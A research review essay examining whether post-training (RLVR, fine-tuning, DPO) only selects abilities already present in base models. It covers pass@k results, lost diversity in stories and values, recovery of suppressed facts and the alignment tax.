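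Sixty-four failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so they can't establish Zhai and colleagues' claim that the five questions are beyond the starting model at any number of attempts. Their own explanation also weakens this claim, because they think training shifted probability toward search strategies the model already had, without adding many new ones. And their "base" model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, had already been tuned, so some of what training brought out could have come from earlier post-training.

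At least in this experiment, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of searches the model tried, but reinforcement learning on its own attempts did not. After the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on expert searches for the same 200 questions, it solved three two-step test questions it had previously missed, but missed seven it had previously solved. The number of different search sequences it tried in 64 attempts fell from 40 per question to 15, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to about 45.

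Cai and colleagues report much larger gains. They worked with five models and repeated a three-part procedure three times. First, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems just within or just beyond the model's reach. Then they fine-tuned the model on solutions that a stronger teacher model had written for 20 to 43 of these problems. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over the models and three benchmarks, the procedure raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while roughly 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

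Reinforcement learning didn't achieve this alone, since training also used the teacher's solutions, and the comparison with ordinary RLVR doesn't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the choice of problems. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One starting model solved only 15.2% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, on a single attempt, yet Wen's group trusted this same reasoning model to judge solutions to the AIME. Its answers may have been cut off or written in a form that the checker didn't accept. If so, some of the gain would come from changes in format.

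A similar effect probably inflates many single-attempt gains from RLVR. Yuan and colleagues found that base models scored higher on every benchmark when the checker accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, so some answers that had been counted as mathematical mistakes were correct but badly presented.

### What the gains mean for the origin claim

A trained model's lead over its base model at large k is as ambiguous as a deficit. If the trained model solves a problem within 256 attempts and the base model doesn't, the base model may lack the solution or may just produce it very rarely. In the second case, training has made a rare ability common, as the hypothesis would predict. The lead that Wen and colleagues found with CoT-Pass@K is ambiguous in the same way. They also prove that if sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, rewarding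 right answers makes sound reasoning more likely on the training problems. This too shifts probability among kinds of reasoning that the model already samples.

The clearest challenge to the origin claim comes from distillation. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math 7B with a version fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model stayed well ahead at every k, and they conclude that it had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. This is plausible because the training data contained reasoning that the smaller model hadn't produced. The result also shows that the limit they found applies to RLVR, not to post-training in general. How much it weakens the origin claim depends on how much of the ability came from the teacher, which the curves don't measure.

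The curriculum result is easier to reconcile with the hypothesis. Over three rounds, each model received between 60 and 103 of the teacher's solutions. Those solutions and the practice problems with their answers make a fairly short program in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, so under their restated hypothesis, the gain would count as a successful adaptation of the starting model. A hundred solutions could still teach the model a method it lacked, which it could then use to solve many problems.

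Reinforcement learning could also, in principle, take a model well beyond its base without a teacher. Suppose a solution needs three steps and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely to show up in a practical experiment. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately and raises its success rate to 50%, the trained model will find the solution in one attempt out of eight. The model would have learned the steps in pretraining and the habit of combining them in post-training. Under the LIMA paper's definition, "capabilities" could mean either the steps or the combination, so it is unclear whether this counts as an ability learned in pretraining.

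## Whether the lost diversity was more than format and error

A maths problem has one right answer, so a model that stops finding it has clearly become worse at something. But most requests to an assistant have many good answers. A model that writes fewer kinds of bedtime story, for example, may only have stopped writing the bad ones.

Suppose a base model answers the same story request 16 times. Six responses turn into advertisements or exam questions, and the other ten are proper stories set in ten different countries. After post-training, all 16 responses are proper stories. If they are still spread about evenly over the ten countries, post-training has removed only errors and unwanted formats, and the strict selection claim holds. If all 16 are set in the same village, post-training has also changed the stories' content. The strict claim then fails, although a defender can still make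 the weaker claim that post-training selects among answers the base model could have written.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3. One was the base model, and six came from the successive stages of two ordinary pipelines: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Each version answered every prompt 16 times at the same temperature, on 15 tasks that included school maths, programming, summaries, stories and questions about values.

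To measure diversity of meaning, the researchers used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, e, that represents what the answer means. They then computed

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the average runs over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. D is zero if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they diverge. A related measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many really different answers the 16 amount to.

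| Version | Base model's diversity retained, 15 tasks | Different stories per 16 (Vendi score) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 6.9 | 56% |
| Think (final) | 38% | 2.6 | 93% |
| Instruct (final) | 34% | 2.6 | 80% |
| RL-Zero | 93% on average | 6.7–7.0 | 50–61% |

Sampling settings explain little of the lost diversity. The base model's recommended settings would have raised its diversity by only about a tenth. The loss wasn't just repeated phrasing either, since on story prompts the tuned models' wording was more varied than the base model's, while the content of the stories became much more alike.

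The 93% figure for the RL-Zero versions doesn't show that reinforcement learning could produce a good assistant without the collapse. These versions had barely learned to be assistants, so they had little opportunity to lose anything. Their maths scores stayed close to the base model's, and a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. It chose the stories of the final Think and Instruct models 97% of the time.

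Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made little difference. Instruct lost 38% at that stage and another 23% during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Think learned from the answers of two related teacher models, while Instruct learned from a broader set of sources. But the two pipelines differ in other ways, and both ended at about the same level of diversity.

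### Setting the wrong answers aside

Some of the base model's variety consisted of mistakes. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, so a model that always gets it right will seem less diverse. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took tasks with checkable answers and marked each of the 16 answers right or wrong. They measured diversity over all the answers and again over only the correct ones. They counted the drop among correct answers as narrowing and attributed the rest of the overall drop to fewer errors.

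On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, diversity over all answers fell from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for Instruct. Among correct programs, it fell from 0.123 to 0.091. The second drop is about a tenth of the first, so on this measure nearly all the lost variety was in incorrect programs.

Other tasks gave very different results. Narrowing made up 83% of the drop on IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (another set of programming problems) and less than 10% on HumanEval. The exact shares depend on how they are calculated. For example, the average scores in the paper's appendix imply about 65% for Think on MBPP, but IFEval still has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest.

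The order makes sense. An IFEval prompt might ask for a letter with no commas, which can still be about almost anything. The base model obeyed such rules almost half the time, so there were fewer errors to remove. On HumanEval, the base model passed the tests in only 1.6% of its attempts, so almost all of its variety came from programs that failed.

That last figure makes HumanEval a poor guide to how much the model narrowed. In 16 attempts, the base model solved at most 23 of the 164 problems, so its diversity among correct programs can be measured only on those few, which were presumably easy. It also did far better on MBPP, where it passed 24% of the time, and one of the RL-Zero versions raised the HumanEval score to 66.5% while hardly improving in mathematics. This suggests that much of the base model's code failed because of its format.

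The rest of the lost diversity, the narrowing among correct answers, isn't necessarily a loss of content. All correct answers to a GSM8K problem end in the same number, so any variety among them lies in the explanation. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers, was 1.7 for the base model's correct answers and 1.3 for Think's. The difference could be a lost method of solution or only a lost format, such as bullet points. On IFEval, an answer counts as correct if it obeys the prompt's rule, such as a ban on commas in a letter, even if it is otherwise nonsense. Some of the narrowing there may therefore come from the removal of bad answers that happened to obey the rule.

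Comparing program structure comes closer to measuring diversity of content. Karouzos and colleagues broke each correct program into small structural pieces and counted how many pieces two programs shared. On MBPP, two correct programs from the base model shared about 7% of their combined pieces, compared with 41% for two from Think. The difference probably reflects a real tendency in Think to solve problems in certain ways, although the base model's overlap would also be lower if it kept writing unrelated code after its solution.

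On MBPP, this narrowing came with little or no loss in problems solved. The base model solved 54% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 58% for Think and 53% for Instruct. RLVR models fall behind their base models at hundreds of attempts, so a loss could still appear with far more than 16.

The result was the opposite on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16 answers fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Training seems to have concentrated the answers on the popular mistake, so some of the lost answers were correct. Only about one in ten answers was marked correct across all the models, so the marking may have been too strict to measure how many correct answers were lost.

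This method can't be used on stories or questions about values, because nobody can mark such answers right or wrong. For many users, a loss of variety would also matter most on these tasks. The judge's strong preference for the tuned models' stories fits Lake and colleagues' view that the missing answers were mostly not worth having, but preferring one story to another doesn't show whether the whole set of stories is better.

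### What changed in the weights

Think's answers might be uniform because of its format, since writing out a long chain of reasoning first could lead the model to the same conclusion every time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models answer without their written reasoning. Accuracy on geometry problems dropped from 51% to 20%, but on most tasks the answers remained about as uniform as before. On story prompts, diversity rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's 0.540. They conclude that the collapse is in the weights rather than the reasoning format.

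Summaries are an exception that the paper's general conclusion omits. When Think summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, the diversity of its summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also became much worse. The judge preferred them to reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38% with reasoning. At least part of the added diversity was therefore probably error rather than a return of the lost variety.

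The test rules out one format as the cause of most of the collapse. Other formats could still be the cause, since the model without its reasoning still writes like an assistant. Finding the cause in the weights doesn't refute the selection claim, because both sides expect the weights to change. A model can't come to prefer a format otherwise. The result does rule out a simple fix at inference time, at least for this kind of prompt.

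Further training might restore some of the variety, but the evidence is limited. In the final reinforcement learning stage, Think regained on average about 4 of the 66 percentage points it had lost, while Instruct lost another 5. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly, though only modestly, undo the narrowing caused by DPO. They also recommend taking fine-tuning answers from more sources, but they didn't test this directly and think it may only slow the fall without raising the final level. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the missing variety is suppressed or erased.

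### What the stories are about

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of content directly. They had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used another model to label eight features of each story, including location, genre and the main character's name. They computed the entropy of the labels, which is zero if every story has the same location or name and rises as the labels become more varied. A character's name is hard to describe as a format, so this measure is better suited to the selection claim than a general score for meaning is.

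The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger tuned models wrote less varied stories, so the gap between base and tuned models grew with size. The decline among tuned models extends a trend first reported with the benchmark NoveltyBench.

Prompting did not close the gap. The researchers tried having the tuned models brainstorm ideas first, or write several different stories in one conversation. The second method helped more. With it, the Llama models' stories no longer became less varied as the models got larger, but they were still less varied than the base models' stories. By the standard that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out, this is some evidence of a real loss. It isn't conclusive, because the prompt formats differed.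 The base models continued an opening that the researchers had written, while the tuned models received an instruction. Many of the base models' stories were also poor or off topic, and the entropy measure counts those too.

Springer and colleagues think the training data is responsible. They write a model's chance of producing a response y to a prompt x as

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z),

where z is what the response is about. R is the chance that the model chooses that subject, and Q is the chance that it then writes this particular text. Ideally, post-training would improve Q and leave R alone. But a set of example answers has its own, usually narrower, range of subjects, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to match both. If the examples contain mostly stories about village girls, the model learns to write well and also learns to write about village girls.

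This would explain the trend with size, because a larger model can match its training examples more closely. In their experiments, models that fitted the fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more examples. They also fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on about 200,000 synthetic stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics afterwards.

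#### Keeping the subjects and changing the style

Their remedy is to make the choice of subject explicit:

1. During pretraining, short tags precede each passage, giving its topic, its location, the people in it and so on. The model learns to write tags as well as text.
2. During fine-tuning, each example answer also has tags, but training ignores the model's errors in predicting them. The model learns how to answer given a subject, and nothing in the training directly teaches it which subjects to prefer.
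3. In use, the model first writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. A user would see only the answer.

At 2.5 billion parameters, the ordinary base model scored 8.56 for variety. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, while the fine-tuned model with tags scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. The tagged model lost no variety relative to its own base model, which had also trained on tags and scored 8.27. The two fine-tuned models scored almost the same on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without.

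This is strong evidence that the usual collapse in diversity goes beyond format and error. If a model can learn an assistant's style and still cover a wide range of subjects, learning the style doesn't require losing that range. The tagged models also wrote more varied stories than ordinary models of comparable quality, so bad stories don't explain the whole difference. The main reservation is that the largest model in this experiment was tiny by current standards.

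The method keeps the range of subjects wide, but entropy doesn't show whether they are the same subjects. A model that swapped fifty locations for fifty others would score just as well. The tags also don't cover rare facts or unusual proofs, although the researchers suggest that tags could one day describe proof strategies. Developers can't simply apply the method to an existing model, because without tags in pretraining, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning.

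When the tagged 2.5-billion-parameter model answered without writing tags first, its score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, almost as low as with ordinary fine-tuning, even though its weights were the same. The plain answers alone would have suggested that the model had lost most of its variety, but a few words of tags were enough to bring it out. Ordinary tuned models may also have suppressed variety, but they have never learned any tags that would reveal it.

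### Views that a model no longer takes

People can reasonably disagree about values, so variety in values is harder to dismiss as error than variety in stories, which may be a matter of taste. In experiments from October 2026, Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of such disagreements and distinguished two kinds of loss. In default collapse, a model almost always takes one side when nobody asks for a particular one. In a loss of steerability, it also fails to take the other side when a user explicitly asks.

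A model could lose diversity in its default answers without losing steerability. It might recommend a detailed travel plan by default but suggest a flexible one to a user who dislikes schedules. This fits the strict selection claim if we stretch "format" to include a default opinion. A loss of steerability is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the model no longer gives an answer even when the prompt selects it.

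The researchers used 2,953 everyday questions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as comfort with uncertainty. They trained a separate copy of each model toward each end of six dimensions, which made 12 runs per model. To test whether the effects spread, they kept all questions about work and family out of training.

After three passes through the training questions, Llama 3.1's default answer was on the trained side essentially every time. The share of questions on which the model could follow both sides fell from 88% to 0.9%. The results were nearly the same for work and family, so the model had learned a general preference, not just a list of answers.

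Disagreement among simulated raters didn't necessarily protect the minority view. With strong reinforcement learning, the model took the trained side by default 92% of the time when the raters were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of them preferred the other side, and 70% when they split 55–45. It would be odd to call the answers lost in the 75–25 case errors, since a quarter of the ratings had favoured them.

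Dierking and colleagues also show that reward training doesn't have to do this. They add a second penalty for straying from a chosen mix of views, q. If p is the mix that ordinary reward training would produce, the ideal result is proportional to

p^(1 − α) · q^α, with α = β / (β + η),

where η is larger when the new penalty is weaker. Suppose ordinary training would favour one view by 99 to 1, the developer wants an even split, and β equals η. The model would then give the minority view about 9% of the time instead of 1%. Within each view, the relative chances of different answers stay as ordinary reward training would leave them. Like the tags, this method separates what a model expresses from how well it expresses it. The researchers have tried an approximate version in only two settings, and they don't claim that it preserves steerability.

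#### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that ignores a request for the other side might be unable to tell which answer the user wants, or it might be able to tell and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate them, they changed the prompt to ask which of the two answers expressed a given side, rather than asking the model to answer from that side. They count a "won't" failure when the model can identify the right answer but doesn't give it on request, and a "can't" failure when it can do neither.

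Most failures were of the second kind. The share of questions on which Llama 3.1 recognised both sides fell from 76% to 11%.

The test can't establish that the model had forgotten what the opposing view was. A question counts as recognised only if the model identifies both sides correctly. A model might have learned to pick the detailed travel plan whenever it sees these two options. Asked which answer shows comfort with uncertainty, it would pick the detailed plan again and score zero on recognition, whether or not it understood the question. Some "can't" failures may therefore come from a strong habit of choosing one option.

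The models' written answers suggest that this happened. The researchers removed the two options, asked Llama 3.1 to argue for the opposing side in its own words, and had a judge model rate the results from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full support for the requested side. The average rating was 6.28 before training and 4.89 late in training, when the model followed both sides on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. The model had become much worse at arguing for the other side, but on average it still leaned that way when asked, so the opposing view was still in the weights.

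### Recovery or relearning

The researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still took the trained side by default 90% of the time. Steerability reached 93–94% on work and family questions, which had appeared in neither round of training. Written arguments also recovered, averaging 6.63 for the requested side, although 13% of answers were unusable.

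The training data makes it difficult to tell recovery from relearning. Unlike the retraining in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, this retraining could have taught the models what the test measured. It used a couple of hundred questions per dimension, with the correct answer marked for both sides. This directly trained the models to tell the two sides apart, a skill they might have learned from scratch and applied to new questions.

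A second experiment shows that recognition training can raise a model's steerability above its starting level. Dierking and colleagues repeated the procedure with American survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Steerability began at 46%, fell to 31% after one-sided training and rose to 66% after recognition training. The rise back to 46% could have been recovery, but the last 20 points must be new skill or better access to an old one. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that RLVR is particularly effective at getting models to adopt a requested perspective. A gain in steerability is therefore not by itself a sign that a hidden ability has returned.

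For the cultural questions, suppression is still the better explanation. The model could argue for the opposing side before the recognition training began, so the training didn't have to teach it what that side stood for. Steerability also returned after a small number of updates and spread to written answers, although the retraining had used only multiple-choice questions. The model may instead have had to relearn the link between a description of a view and the option that matches it.

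A control that used the same recognition questions to train a model that never had the ability would help settle how much was relearning. If that model needed far more questions than the collapsed models did to reach 95%, the collapsed models must have kept most of what they needed.

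## Whether rare facts are gone from the model or only from its answers

Lost facts are the hardest case for the selection claim. A defender can always argue about what counts as a format when the losses involve stories or opinions. That is much harder with facts, because the difference between the right area of a lake and a wrong one isn't a matter of format. The weaker version of the claim, that post-training selects among answers, can survive if the fact is only suppressed, but it fails if the fact is erased, because a model can't select an answer it no longer stores.

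Facts are also easier to test than skills, because a model can't work most of them out. A model that has lost a proof might find it again by reasoning, but one that has lost the name of the club where Oasis first played can only guess. If it later gives the right name without anyone having supplied it, the model had probably stored it all along.

### Bringing back a fact without supplying it

Zheng and colleagues used invented people to test whether missing facts could be recovered. If an intervention that contains none of those facts restores many more of them than guessing would, the facts were still in the weights. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because another intervention might have worked.

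Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show that the intervention can be small. They taught a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of invented countries. First, one copy of the model saw 1,000 capitals only in plain statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical plain statements.

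Both copies gave the right new capital more than 99% of the time when asked to complete "The capital of X is". The researchers then tried a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training. The copy trained on five forms was right 97.7% of the time, and the other copy was never right. Four times as much training on the new capitals made no difference.

Yet the failing copy had stored the capitals. Jang and colleagues compared the model's internal state after prompts ending in "is" with its state after prompts ending in a colon, and turned the difference into a single vector. Adding this vector to the model's state just before it answered raised accuracy on the list entries from 0 to 92.1%. The prompts used to make the vector referred to "the value of" a country and never mentioned capitals. The same vector was also used for every country, so it can't have supplied the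 individual capitals. Conversely, giving the successful prompt the internal state from the list entry cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

Practising a form even helped when the practice answers were wrong. After training on mismatched countries and capitals, the model averaged 68% accuracy on two unfamiliar forms, compared with 1% after training on plain statements alone. Jang and colleagues therefore agree with the hypothesis that a model can learn a format separately from any content. But their models were tiny, the facts were new and artificial, and the models hadn't been trained as assistants. The experiment shows that a stored fact can be completely inaccessible from a particular prompt, but not how often post-training causes this.

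### Reinforcement learning on other facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues applied a test of this kind to real facts. They used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models to answer short factual questions without writing out any reasoning, rewarding only correct answers.

The test questions had to ask for different facts from the training questions. The researchers searched for test questions that resembled training questions, used a language model to judge whether each pair asked for the same fact, and removed the test question if it did. This removed about 9% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 5% of those in TriviaQA. A test question could stay if it asked for a different fact about the same person or place as a training question.

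| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after training. The average relative gain was about 27%, or about 36% without SimpleQA, a very hard set on which there was no consistent gain. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers to the same training questions helped much less, adding less than 3 points for any model on Natural Questions, compared with 13 to 16 for reinforcement learning. So rewarding the models for recalling facts on their own improved their answers to new questions much more than giving them more facts did.

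The rarer a fact had been in a model's answers before the training, the less likely the trained model was to recover it. For each test question that a model had at first got wrong, Yang and colleagues counted the correct answers among 128 samples taken before the training. When 9 to 16 samples were correct, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time, and when 65 or more were correct, about 84%. When none were correct, it still got 6–13% of the questions right.

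That last group probably mixes rare facts with deeply hidden ones, since 128 samples can easily miss an answer that a model gives 0.5% of the time. Results with more samples also suggest that many of the missing answers were merely rare. The trained models did about as well with one or two samples as the original models did with 16 or 32, but the gap was much smaller when both had 256 samples. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mostly made existing answers more likely and did not add new facts. But a correct answer within 256 samples is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it sounds, because that many guesses at a year or a common surname will often include the right one.

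The most useful training questions were the ones the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. An equally large set of easy questions produced only 31%. The model eventually produced some of the missing answers during training, and rewarding them improved its recall of other facts too.

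#### How much of the gain was recall

The measured gain probably overstates the improvement in recall. Another language model, Qwen2.5 72B, graded the answers in both training and testing. As a check, people graded 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after. Qwen never accepted an answer that people rejected, so the models had apparently not learned to fool it. But it rejected 11 correct answers from before the training and only 5 from after. Correct answers rose from 45 to 59 by Qwen's count, but from 56 to 64 by the human count. Some of the gain may therefore have come from answers becoming easier to grade, which is a change of format. These samples are too small to show how much.

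The SimpleQA results are a more serious problem for the view that rare facts are always recoverable. Yang and colleagues suggest that training fails when a model is almost never right, because there are so few correct answers to reward. That can't fully explain the result, since models trained on the easier sets also made little progress on SimpleQA. These small models may never have stored the answers, or the answers may be too deeply suppressed for this method to recover.

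The study also can't show what ordinary post-training did to these facts. The results that the paper labels "Base" come from instruction-tuned models before the extra training, and the paper doesn't compare them with the same models straight after pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that tuned models store facts that are missing from their answers. But this is also true of pretrained models, and the facts recovered here may have been just as hard to get from them.

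#### Recovery by thinking

Letting a model think before it answers also supplies no facts. In the reasoning models that Calderon and colleagues tested, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. If thinking mainly improved the models' guesses, we would expect these rates to be closer.

The strongest models usually stored rare facts but had trouble recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% of those from popular pages. Without thinking, it could recall 63% of the encoded rare facts and 85% of the encoded popular ones. Smaller models stored fewer facts, and Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23% of all those in the benchmark. The study didn't include its base version, so it's unclear whether pretraining never stored these facts or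 post-training erased them.

### Comparing what base and tuned models know

*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison of base and tuned models, prompts each model with a list of 50 pairs, such as names and birth years, followed by a new name. The prompt contains no question, so the model has to infer what the pairs have in common. It gets the fact right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of 99 alternatives, so a wordy style can't lower its score.

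The tuned model scored lower in 12 of 13 comparisons, which covered 50 kinds of fact. The drops ranged from less than a point for a tuned version of Llama 7B to 24 points for Gemma 7B, which fell from 74.9% to 51.1%.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that the base models already knew most of what the tuned models knew, which would support the origin claim. Their overlap figures run from 0.56 to 0.93, with Gemma 7B lowest, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of the facts the tuned model knew or of the facts the base model knew. If 0.56 were the share of the tuned Gemma's facts that the base model also knew, the overlap would be lower than chance, because the base model knew about 75% of all the facts. The second reading makes more sense. On that reading, the base model knew roughly 80% of what the tuned Gemma knew, so the conclusion holds, but the tuned model also failed on 44% of the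 facts that its base model got right.

That would be a large loss, but the facts may not have been erased. A bare list of names and dates looks more like pretraining text than like a conversation, and Jang and colleagues' experiment shows how badly a model can do with an unsuitable prompt. Wu and colleagues did not try to recover the missing facts.

### Knowing an answer and producing it

A model can also lose the ability to produce answers while still recognising them. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three instruction-tuned models new facts from 9,600 short questions and answers about either engineering or biomedicine. The models' scores then fell by an average of 35 points on four general benchmarks that require a written answer, including maths and coding. On MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of the answer options, scores fell by an average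 of 0.4 points.

Most of the damage seems to have come from the models imitating their short training answers. The typical response to a set of instruction-following prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. One fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter urging a friend to vote. On a set of reasoning problems, the share of answers from which a program couldn't extract a result rose from 6% to 45%.

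The MMLU scores don't show that the models' knowledge was intact, because MMLU has different questions from the other benchmarks and is a less demanding test of memory. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits of information, while giving a lake's area to within 5% takes about 7. A model could therefore lose most of the detail and still pick the right option. Shi and colleagues also started from tuned models and didn't test rare facts.

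#### Ninety per cent recovered with four examples

*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test we need. They fine-tuned base Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, with answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, which was unrelated to the training, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

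The researchers then examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model hadn't. In 232 of them (77.3%), the fine-tuned model's answer failed because of its format or length. For instance, the model might begin with the right name and continue into an explanation. When the prompt included four worked examples, the fine-tuned model answered 270 of the 300 (90%) correctly. At least 38 of those 270 must have come from the 68 questions where format and length weren't the problem. Some of the original answers to those 68 were wrong, but others were correct and worded in a way that the scoring rejected.

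Chen and colleagues also asked for the same facts in different ways. Accuracy on written answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The model also ranked the first token of the correct answer highest about as often as before. This is stronger evidence than the multiple-choice result that the model still has the facts, because the correct token had to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. The first-token test can still miss a loss when that token is only part of a name.

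So for these questions, most of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the model answered, as the selection claim predicts. But the model had been through narrow medical training that changed only a small set of added weights, not the full process of becoming an assistant. TriviaQA also contains many fairly well-known facts. Accuracy on PopQA, which has more obscure ones, fell from 19.3% to 11.6%, a larger relative drop, and the researchers didn't report a recovery test there.

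Worked examples in the prompt did not eliminate the loss in Gemma 3. Khalil and Mourad already included them in every prompt of their contest system, and the tuned weights still lowered its score. Long answers can't explain the results on areas either, because the system used only the text before the first line break and extracted only a number from it. The fall in Gemma 3 27B's sample ceiling from 0.95 to 0.69 therefore remains unexplained. A little training on other facts might still restore the missing areas.

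### Losses that resist a simple correction

Some losses are hard to undo without changing the weights. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026; a different Yang) studied 14 pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it that had been through instruction tuning or further pretraining. The later versions were often worse at predicting ordinary web text. If training had only made certain words, such as "Sure" or "However", more likely everywhere, a fixed penalty on each of those words should undo the damage.

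A fixed bonus or penalty for each token recovered less than 10% of the loss, and adding a change of temperature raised this to at most 36%. Even that isn't good evidence that the facts were only suppressed, because the same correction recovered 29% of the loss in a simulation where Yang damaged a model at random, without deliberately shifting its word preferences or temperature.

This counts against the simplest version of the selection claim, that tuning makes certain words more likely by the same amount in every context. It doesn't show that anything was erased, because the correction is the same in every context and so can't favour one capital for one country and another for the next. The correction would probably fail on Jang and colleagues' list entries too, even though that model had stored nearly all the capitals.

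#### Avoiding the loss in the first place

Several groups have reduced such losses by keeping the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the original's. Shi and colleagues saved the original model's answers to general instructions and trained the new model to match the original's predictions on those answers. This cut the average decline on five general benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as without this step. Chen and colleagues matched the base model on Wikipedia passages instead, after removing any that contained the test questions or their answers. Their method avoided about a third of the drop on TriviaQA and nearly half on PopQA. Ordinary training on the same passages made both drops larger, so the benefit came from matching the base model, not from the extra text.

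These two methods protected models that were learning a specialised subject. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary assistant training, using 15,000 general instructions and a small Qwen model. Matching the model's earlier outputs and freezing some of its weights each helped it forget fewer facts. The first method did this without making the model a worse assistant, while the second made it modestly worse. Some post-training even improves recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than their base versions. A model evidently doesn't have to lose many facts to learn an assistant's format, so when it does lose them, the way it was trained is a likely cause.

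However, preventing the loss can't show whether lost facts are suppressed or erased, because keeping a model close to its earlier version would protect against both.

#### The missing experiment

None of these studies applies a strong recovery method to facts that a base model gives and its ordinary assistant version doesn't. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for this test. Researchers could collect facts that the base model gives reliably and the tuned model almost never gives under any prompt. They could leave out questions that the tuned model refuses to answer, since it may well know those answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* points out that post-training can teach a model to hedge or abstain when a question is obscure. Researchers could then train the tuned model to recall other facts, as Yang and colleagues did, and test whether it gives the collected ones.

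A second set of equally difficult questions, which neither model had been able to answer, would show how much of the recovery was guesswork. If the model could answer 40% of the questions the base model knew and 5% of the second set after training, most of the recovered facts must have survived post-training. If it could answer 5% of each, the lost facts would look no different from facts the model had never learned. That would be the best evidence so far of erasure, although a stronger method might still recover those facts.

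## What each view implies for measuring the alignment tax

Until someone runs that experiment, we can't say whether the areas missing from Gemma 3's answers are suppressed or erased, but developers and users still need to measure the loss. The usual measure is the alignment tax, the capability a model loses as a side effect of post-training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the base model's score on a general set of tests minus the same model's score after safety training. The three views of the hypothesis imply different interpretations of the result.

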